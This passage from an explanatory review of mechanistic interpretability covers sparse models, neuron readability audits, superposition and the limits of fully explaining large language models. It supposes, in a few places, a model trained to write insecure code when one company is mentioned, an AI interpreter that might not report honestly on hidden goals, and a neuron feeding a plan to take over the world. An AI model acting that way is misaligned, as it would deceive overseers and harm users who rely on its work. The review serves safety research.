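| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 5% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. This result does not depend on pruning, so Drori's criticism does not affect it. It supports the claim that sparse training makes models easier to read. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the stricter test, and a function that passes shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

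The rates also depend on what the explanatory functions can express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. The functions could not easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights that failed may still have a clear role. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

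### Sparsity in larger models

Researchers have since made larger models sparse using less compute. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained finished models to use fewer attention links between tokens. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% of its links, while its loss rose only from 2.24 to 2.29. Some task circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges than before. These edges connect whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, so the counts are not comparable with OpenAI's. The weights inside each block stay dense, and these circuits do not explain what happens there.

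A small model can also be sparse in its activations instead of its weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. Its neurons had an automated interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss. As in OpenAI's study, extra width made up for the sparsity. According to the formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models, cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. High interpretability scores should be read with caution, since features of random transformers can also score highly.

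Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model altogether. They approximate a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections, and researchers can remove a unit to see what it does. When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time, the circuits needed fewer edges than those from rival methods that preserved the model's behaviour equally well. Errors built up when they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the small model GPT-2, so they had to retrain the remaining nonzero values. They replaced a single matrix in the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters.

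## Whether larger networks are harder to read

OpenAI's sparse models became easier to read as they grew, but OpenAI had trained them to be readable. Most language models in use are dense. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow. Studies of single neurons in 2023 seemed to support this worry. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence about neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had started one of the 2023 studies.

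### The neurons of GPT-2 XL

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. They scored each label by the correlation between the activity predicted from it and the neuron's real activity.

Just over 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). By a more generous standard, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports, the labels explained more than half of the variation in activity for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. (The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so this takes a correlation of about 0.71.)

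Most labels explained very little. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports an average score of 0.147 in layer 10, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation. The researchers also searched the layer for weighted combinations of neurons that were easy to label, and these averaged 0.718. This suggested that the meaning lay in combinations rather than single neurons, but such a search may find combinations that the network doesn't use.

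Scores fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggested that neurons in later layers might be harder to explain. Similarly, a different method described neurons accurately in early layers but gradually got worse in later ones.

The fall in scores shows that one method worked less well on larger models, and the method may be as much the cause as the models. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and stronger labelling models got higher scores. If larger models have neurons that respond to subtler patterns, a weak labeller would miss more of those patterns.

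### A one-layer model and nine image models

Small networks can be hard to read too. Also in 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer language model were, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0. Cammarata explains that this score meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Because the model was small and had only one layer, its size and depth can't explain the low scores.

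*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether the scale of an image model affects how well people can interpret its units. A unit is usually a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. The study compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

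When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. People did at least as well with GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, as with the rest, and slightly worse with the newest designs. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought larger models might be easier to read because more features could have their own unit, but they found no sign of this.

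The 80% score also overstates how well people understood the units, because they had learned what activates a unit most strongly but little about the rest of its behaviour. The two test images were normally the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When the researchers instead chose images from around the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped steeply in both models they tested.

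The nine models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, and even the largest is far smaller than a modern language model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) did find a change with size among still smaller language models, with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters. Removing neurons associated with the agent of a sentence, the one who does something, harmed the smaller models but improved the larger ones. Neurons for different roles also interfered with each other in the larger models but not in the smaller ones.

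### How superposition explained the results

For several years the main explanation for unreadable neurons was superposition. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the task requires six features. The network could represent only the three most common features, with one neuron for each. Or it could use superposition and represent all six as overlapping patterns across the three neurons. Two features may then be confused when they occur together, but this adds little error if they rarely do.

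A neuron in such a network would respond to unrelated things that seldom appear together. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to do this, including one in an image model that responded to both poetry and dice. Understanding the network would first require separating the overlapping features, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

Superposition fits the one-layer model well, since a small network has too few neurons to give each feature of text its own. It fits the falling scores in larger models less well, because extra neurons should ease the shortage unless the number of features grows even faster.

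Unreadable neurons are also weak evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, as in the loan network.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and Olah presented it in 2020 as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts.

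Years later Cammarata looked at the same grid of images for a single thing they might show, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to the faces of foxes and to flames, and round shapes reduce its activity. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

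He reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose or outline across many kinds of object. He thinks people had missed them because they were looking for neurons that matched nouns. He suggests describing a neuron to someone without naming any group of objects.

People who look for a link between the things a neuron responds to may find one just because they are looking. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary on the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, all of which come from Italy. A clever reader could probably find a similar link in many random lists. The V-shape description is more convincing because it also covers flames and rules out snail shells. The best test would be to write the description down first, then see how well it predicts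 the neuron's response to new images.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition in a circuit. He and Olah had found a neuron for cars whose output spread to several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. When he checked again, he found that no later neuron uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

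### InceptionV1 retrained

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata now attributes this to the network's design, which overloaded its later layers, and to weak tools, which made those layers seem even harder to interpret. Since then, engineers have changed how they build networks so that deep layers learn better. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with changes of this kind, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

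If the network had mixed its concepts because it had too few neurons, a new design with no extra neurons should not have helped so much. A defender of superposition could answer that the old design caused a local shortage in the last layers and the new one removed it. But Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size, which is harder to explain by a local shortage. The small versions had broader neurons. For example, one covered many kinds of car, while a large version had separate neurons for specific cars.

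These findings seem to conflict with those of Zimmermann and colleagues. Their nine models included several with newer designs, and none was easier to read than the original GoogLeNet. People also did not do clearly worse on GoogLeNet's later layers. But the two studies used different measures. Zimmermann's participants picked the image that activates a unit more, which is easier than saying what the unit detects, while Cammarata's figure depends on what he and his tools count as "easily interpretable". Giving participants the same picture test on the retrained networks could settle part of the disagreement.

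### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its range during training from one thing to a related thing, and from there to another. His example is a neuron in a language model:

1. The neuron first detects the letters "iy".
2. It comes to detect "diy", which contains those letters.
3. It then detects "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy".

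Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step makes sense, and someone with copies of the model saved during training can trace the neuron's development. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He saw them expanding to neighbouring features, with no arbitrary jumps.

On this account, each neuron in a larger network can cover a narrower range of inputs. If one neuron has to cover all cars, its examples will include taxis, racing cars and toy cars seen from every angle, and a reader may struggle to see what they share. A neuron for taxis has examples that look alike. Neurons in larger models would therefore be easier to recognise, contrary to the common belief that larger models are harder to read.

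Superposition also predicts that extra neurons make a network easier to read. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes toy models in which more neurons per layer led to less polysemanticity. In small networks, superposition predicts neurons that mix unrelated things, whereas recursive generalization predicts neurons that are broad but coherent. Cammarata's small versions of InceptionV1 fit the second prediction, but that is evidence from only one image model.

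Some independent support comes from theory. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies ordinary networks on data that fall into clusters, each with its own rule for the right answer. During training, a substantial fraction of the neurons each specialised in a single cluster, although nothing in the network's design required it. Many of these neurons were active mainly on inputs from their cluster. Real text is much less neatly grouped than this data.

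Width may also matter less than Cammarata's account suggests. Korznikov and colleagues scored a dense model with as many neurons as their sparse one. It reached 0.67, while the sparse model reached 0.87 and the dense model with the same loss reached 0.61. In these small models, about three quarters of the improvement from 0.61 to 0.87 came from limiting how many neurons could be active at once.

### Neurons in newer language models

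Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL. With help from current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, counted neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

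Some neurons that looked like arbitrary mixtures turned out, on closer examination, to have a single function. One neuron in a leading model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses encoded in Base64. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali also contained words with "pr". Another neuron responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to have unrelated functions as well. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Such a tool would probably do worst in late layers, where the model is closest to producing its next word. This may partly explain why late layers looked so unreadable in 2023.

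The rise from 70% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen3-32B does not prove that larger models are easier to read. Qwen3-32B is also years newer and has a different design, and the first figure counts neurons while the second counts poles. A neuron with one job at its positive end and an unrelated job at its negative end could count as two clean poles. Isolating the effect of size would require auditing models of different sizes from the same family in the same way.

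### Why 1.7% and 70% are not comparable

The two figures for GPT-2 XL describe the same network with the same weights, so the difference between them comes entirely from the tools and the standard for calling a neuron readable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, similarly says that the headline jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

An older result shows how much the standard matters. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary transformer. This rose to 60% when Anthropic's researchers changed the function that turns a neuron's sum into its activation, so that neurons in a layer competed with one another. (The change may have made some other features harder to find.)

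| Model | What counts as readable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | label explains over half of the variation in activity | 1.7% |
| Ordinary transformer in the SoLU study | a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | pole has one main job | about 90% |

The 2023 standard was much stricter because the label had to predict how active the neuron would be. Suppose the *Titanic* neuron has an activation of 10 on the one token in a thousand that refers to the ship, 2 on the 5% of tokens about other voyages, and zero elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but Cammarata does say that the neuron responds weakly to voyages and steam engines. The label "the *Titanic*" describes what the neuron responds to most strongly, but it would explain only about 34% of the variation in activity on ordinary text, so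 the neuron would fail the 2023 test.

In this example, the weak activations total ten times as much activity as the strong ones. Whether the neuron should count as readable depends on whether the rest of the network uses the weak activations. The people in the picture tests also did well on the strongest activations but much worse on slightly weaker ones.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

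Part of this dispute is about whether related meanings count as one meaning or several. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reported widespread polysemanticity among neurons in large language models. Its system sorts a neuron's activations into groups, each with its own meaning, and refines the explanation against the neuron's real activity. The refined explanations predicted activity significantly better than labels written in one pass. A neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" might count as polysemantic in this study and as having one main function in Cammarata's, even though its behaviour is the same.

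Related meanings help a reader if knowing one makes it easier to guess the others. Anyone who knows that a neuron responds to V shapes can guess that it will respond to a fox. But nobody could guess "do it yourself" from "iy", so an explanation of the "iy" neuron has to list its meanings, just as it would for an arbitrary mixture. Recursive generalization usefully explains how the neuron got its meanings, but it doesn't always shorten the label.

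The simplest check would be to score the new labels for GPT-2 XL with the 2023 method. If most of them explained over half of the variation, better tools would account for the change, but if few did, the looser standard would account for it. Scores for a version of the network with random weights would also help, as they did for sparse autoencoders.

Cammarata warns against making too much of his percentages. They change with how weak activations are treated and with what counts as a single thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early readers felt lost without a rough number. He asks people to treat it as a broad indication and not to optimise it directly. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and promises a companion paper with more detail. Neither that paper nor an independent replication seems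 to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Where superposition is harder to avoid

The case for superposition is stronger for the lists of numbers that carry information between a transformer's layers. A model may have more than 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only a few thousand numbers in each list. If every token has its own direction in the space of possible lists, the directions can't all be perpendicular.

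Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower limit on this overlap. For ν directions in a space with m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

Two directions have an overlap of 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same or opposite. With 50,000 directions, the limit is about 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.015 in 4,096. Interference depends on the square of the overlap, so quadrupling the number of dimensions reduces the limit on interference to about a quarter.

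One toy model has to compress a large number of features, some common and others rare, into a small space and then recover them. With weak superposition, the model represented only the most common features, and its loss depended on how often the others occurred. With strong superposition, it represented all the features with some overlap, and its loss was roughly inversely proportional to the width of the space. Loss was also lower with strong superposition at the same width, which is a reason to expect training to favour superposition.

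Liu and colleagues then found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined. Loss fell as width increased, much as it had in the toy model. Wider models therefore have less interference, but superposition remains at the sizes they studied.

This evidence is consistent with Cammarata's audit, because the directions in these lists are not neurons. A neuron can respond to one thing and still write its output in a direction that overlaps with many others. But the evidence counts against his broader suggestion that networks learn in only one way, by grouping related things together, and that superposition is too rare to make them harder to study.

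Superposition within neurons also remains possible. Korznikov and colleagues took a layer of 8,192 neurons from their sparse model and trained a dense layer with an eighth as many to imitate it. The small layer reproduced the output with a normalised error of only 7.8%. They use this as a realistic case of polysemanticity emerging under compression, with features learned from text rather than invented by experimenters. The experiment shows that a network can pack the work of many neurons into far fewer, but not how often ordinary training does so.

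### From single neurons to groups

A network's neurons may be better units of study than researchers believed in 2023, at least for some behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for small groups of neurons that work together, without specifying the groups' functions in advance. It found thousands, including groups for grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons in one layer passed tests for being both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

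On the other prompts, no group of that size passed, even though most of the neurons involved might have clear labels by Cammarata's standard. Nanda's deeper worry is that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture from what single neurons respond to, because a neuron that responds to pointed objects could have a quite different role when it is active together with others.

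## Why large language models may resist a comprehensive explanation

A comprehensive explanation of a language model would have to cover its responses to prompts that nobody has tried, so a clear label for every neuron would not be enough. Some researchers doubt that people will ever have such an explanation, and most of their reasons would hold even if Cammarata is right about neurons. They point to the amount of knowledge in a large model, computations that have no shortcut, and the limits of human readers. Others point to what current tools fail to capture and the many ways in which parts can combine.

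### The amount of stored knowledge

A language model can give the capital of Texas, the boiling point of ethanol and the past tense of irregular verbs in dozens of languages. Few of these facts follow from one another, so no short rule can replace them. A comprehensive explanation would have to include them all, which would make it far too long for a person to read.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, is unlikely to be reducible to a paragraph. If it were, they add, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

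The size of the file overstates the difficulty, because training doesn't fill every bit of every weight with information. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models retained. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in roughly 2,500 bits a minute, if each word carries about 10 bits. Reading everything would take

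3.6 trillion / 2,500 = 1.44 billion minutes

or about 2,700 years without a break.

This is a rough upper estimate. The largest models in the experiment had about 1.5 billion parameters, and a model trained on ordinary text uses some of its capacity for general patterns, which may have short descriptions. But even if only a thousandth of the capacity held unrelated facts, reading them would still take almost three years.

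Hendrycks and Hiscott's one-paragraph standard is too strict, though. An engineer could learn a lot about a model from a 400,000-word manual, which takes about 27 hours to read. The question is whether such a manual could leave out most of the facts and still explain the model.

An explanation of a language model could describe how the model looks up facts without listing the facts themselves, which would stay in the weights, where a computer can retrieve them. Similarly, an explanation of a library's catalogue and shelf marks lets a visitor find any book without describing what each book says.

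There is some evidence that one description can explain how a language model handles many different inputs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". A single description of this mechanism covers many cities and states. But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model relied partly on a memorised association.

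Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the cases where the risks lie. An explanation that omits them is shorter but less useful for safety. This objection applies to the library comparison.

The objection is strongest where a stored item affects how the model behaves. Books don't change how a library runs, but a language model has no clear boundary between its facts and its procedures. Suppose training makes a model tend to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions one company. In the weights, this tendency could look much like the association between Dallas and Austin. Someone who explained only the general lookup mechanism would miss it. The library reply therefore works for encyclopaedic knowledge, which is probably most of what the model stores, but fails for exceptions like this one.

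### Computations without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if nobody can work out its result much faster than by running every step. Even very simple rules can produce such computations. In Rule 110, one of the systems he studied, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can run any computer program, so a general shortcut for predicting its behaviour would also work for every program, and some programs provably have no shortcut.

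Wolfram applied the idea to machine learning in a 2024 essay. He built tiny networks out of similar cells and trained them by making random changes and keeping those that did not make the results worse. The networks learned their tasks, but he could not find an intelligible mechanism in them. He concluded that training finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together, as a mason fits rough stones into a wall. If large networks work the same way, the shortest account of how they produce an output may be a record of the whole calculation.

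Tiny networks trained by random changes are weak evidence about transformers, in which researchers have found intelligible mechanisms, such as the one for looking up state capitals. An irreducible computation can also be well understood. Engineers know every step of a hash function, even though they must run it to learn its output.

The lack of a shortcut hardly matters for a single token, since anyone with the model can run it. Long tasks are harder. Suppose a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the action comes at the end of a chain of a million layers. The model also chooses its tokens partly at random, and its actions may depend on the results of web searches or programs it runs along the way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, lists the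 growing reliance on sampling, long conversations and outside tools among the reasons near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

Even an irreducible process can have predictable properties. A computer has to read a whole list of names to find the one that comes 500th alphabetically, but a programmer can prove, without seeing the list, that a sorting program will put it in order. People who supervise a language model want to know things like whether it will reveal a customer's data, and they rarely need to predict the exact wording of its next answer. Whether it reveals the data may depend on a mechanism far simpler than the whole computation.

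Hendrycks and Hiscott make the related point that meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule. They conclude that researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons and work down from there, instead of starting with neurons and circuits. If they are right, irreducibility is a reason to choose a different level of explanation and does not rule explanation out.

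However, general patterns are a poor guide to exceptions. A forecaster can predict a mild May but still be unable to rule out a night of frost. Many safety questions are about whether a model will *ever* do something, and Wolfram's argument provides no way to tell in advance which of these questions have a shortcut.

### The limits of human readers

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that the limits of human understanding may prevent a comprehensive explanation. In a 2019 paper, he calls an AI system unexplainable if nobody can explain some of its decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no person can fully understand an accurate explanation of some of its decisions. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, while an advanced system may weigh thousands of factors or use concepts that nobody has learned. Any explanation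 of such a decision therefore has to leave something out or be too hard for people to understand.

Human decisions can also be hard to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who picks one parking space over the one next to it. Sometimes the driver has a clear reason, such as the shade of a tree, but often the choice results from many small influences that the driver cannot list. Similarly, if a lender's model weighed 200 inputs about equally, the four largest would explain very little of its decision to refuse an applicant.

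Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on requiring an explanation to be completely accurate and understandable to a single person. Nobody understands every part of an airliner either. Specialists understand the wings, the engines or the software, and they agree on how these parts have to work together.

Labelling ten million neurons at ten minutes each would take 1.7 million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 people, which is feasible. Explaining what the neurons do together takes much longer. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance.

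Dividing the work also requires parts that people can study separately. A wing designer needs to know the engine's weight and thrust but not how its fuel pump works. In a transformer, all the components exchange information through shared lists of numbers, so one specialist's explanation may depend on many others. Lindsey and colleagues found some fairly independent mechanisms, including the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. But on almost every prompt they studied, several mechanisms ran in parallel, and some competed.

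Other AI systems could instead do much of the reading, and they don't need explanations that fit in human short-term memory. Cammarata used AI tools for his audits, and *The Beauty of Something Grown* suggests that AI agents could do much of this kind of analysis at scale.

Whether an AI reader's understanding of a model would count as human understanding depends on what people can do with it. If the AI reader reports that the model will close long nested lists with one bracket too few, a person can test this in a minute without following the analysis, and can then rely on it. If it reports that the model has no hidden goals, no quick test can confirm this, so a person who can't check the analysis has to trust that the AI reader was thorough and reported honestly.

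Using AI to interpret models therefore helps more with showing that a model contains something than with showing that something is absent. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as its own research programme and discuss how to govern it and combine it with human analysis. They separately discuss having models interpret themselves, where the model doing the interpreting is also the one whose trustworthiness is in question.

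### What current tools leave out

Researchers can study only what their tools reveal, no matter how many of them there are. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, as saying that a large fraction of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity without seeing it. Similarly, researchers can measure how much of a model's activity a sparse autoencoder's features fail to reproduce, but they don't know what the missing part does.

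Some of what remains unexplained probably consists of rare features. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with roughly a billion features. The rarest concepts therefore require the largest autoencoders, and they may include the exceptions that matter for safety.

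A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary may still not capture everything in a model's activity. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2024) studied the difference between a model's activity and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. A linear formula could predict about half of this error from the activity. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, so it may be different in kind. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

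Superposition was once the main worry, but in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) Olah described five more obstacles. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls the remaining approximation error significant and reports no sign of it going away. The features that researchers have found are also in some doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says that different teams produced different maps of the same model's features, and that the labels were vaguer than people first thought.

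### How much an attribution graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues provide an unusually frank estimate of how far such tools reach. They used attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to one output. Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a replacement model in which features take the place of the original neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million features.
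2. For a given prompt, they add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They copy the attention patterns from the original.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, then remove the nodes and connections that contribute little.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppress or activate some of these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

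One of the graphs showed how the model writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. But they found features for rhyming words active before the second line in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

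Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify, and "satisfying" is their own judgement. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and because a graph copies the model's attention patterns, it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

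Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple responses involved so many steps that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully. A large share of the steps were uninteresting. In an addition problem, for example, many features indicate only that the text is about numbers, and many others make a number more likely as the next token. A reader could summarise these features in a line, so the graph is easier to explain than its size suggests, provided that somebody has first checked that they do nothing else of interest.

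A tool's failures are weak evidence about the limits of explanation, because someone may build a better tool. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. Because neurons are the model's own parts, this approach avoids the error introduced by replacing them with learned features. Researchers must still work out what each neuron in a circuit is for.

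It is hard to tell whether coverage has improved since the estimate of a quarter. In 2026, a search for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 10.3% of new prompts, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the search used a stricter test on a different model.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model, at a given size, that best approximates the full model's output. In a variety of models, a small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most probable next tokens. This suggests that typical behaviour may be easier to explain, but an explanation of the most probable tokens could leave out an improbable harmful output entirely. If such an output appears in one of every million responses, and people request a billion responses a day, it appears about 1,000 times a day.

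### How the parts combine

Suppose that better tools give a clear account of almost every part. An explanation of a behaviour may still need many parts at once. If it needs 100 parts, and researchers understand each one with an independent probability of 0.97, the probability that they understand all of them is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

To have a 95% chance of understanding all 100, they would need to understand each one with a probability of about 0.9995.

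The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Researchers could understand 97% of behaviours completely if the parts that nobody understands all belong to the same few behaviours, but if those parts are spread evenly, almost every behaviour involves a few of them. An explanation may also hold despite a gap or two, since some parts matter less than others. A high score for single neurons, such as those in Cammarata's audits, could therefore accompany complete explanations of most behaviours or of very few.

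Understanding every part separately may not be enough either. In the full version of Nanda's example, which Hindustan Times reports, the neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it and a neuron for socks are active together. Ten million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs, so nobody can examine every combination.

Lindsey and colleagues found a milder version of this. One of the Texas features in their example responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its connection with law didn't matter for the answer "Austin", but it might matter most on another prompt, so the feature's role can change even though its meaning stays the same. Cammarata has come to think of neurons in a similar way. In a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he says that a neuron's job is often to open or close a region of the network, and that it is better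 to ask what a neuron lets through than whether it has a single meaning.

Experiments on single parts of a model can also be misleading because other parts sometimes compensate when researchers switch one off, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls self-repair. The output may then barely change even though the missing part was doing important work. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that a network's organisation matters more than its individual components.

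Cammarata expects the difficulty to decrease as researchers understand more of a network. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes him comparing the work to a crossword, where every solved word narrows down the ones that cross it. Understanding a whole network might then be easier than understanding only the parts that seem most important. On this view, the 5% figure is too pessimistic, because the probabilities are not independent and the hardest parts become easier once researchers know what surrounds them. Cammarata suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he presents the idea as highly speculative.

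The crossword comparison is imperfect because crossing letters show whether an answer fits, while a vague label for a neuron can fit the labels around it and still be wrong. A neuron labelled "legal text" would look plausible in any graph about law, even if it responded only to rental contracts. For understanding to build up as it does in a crossword, researchers would have to test their labels by predicting what happens when they change a neuron's activity.

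Other researchers think very little of this understanding exists yet. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

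Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the audit in which about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, because the two concern different things. The audit tested whether someone could describe what activates a neuron. Hilton's organisation wants explanations that an algorithm can use to estimate a network's behaviour, which is a much stricter standard. There is no agreed unit for measuring a model's workings, so his percentage is best read as an expert's judgement of how much remains to be explained.

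### What partial explanations can do

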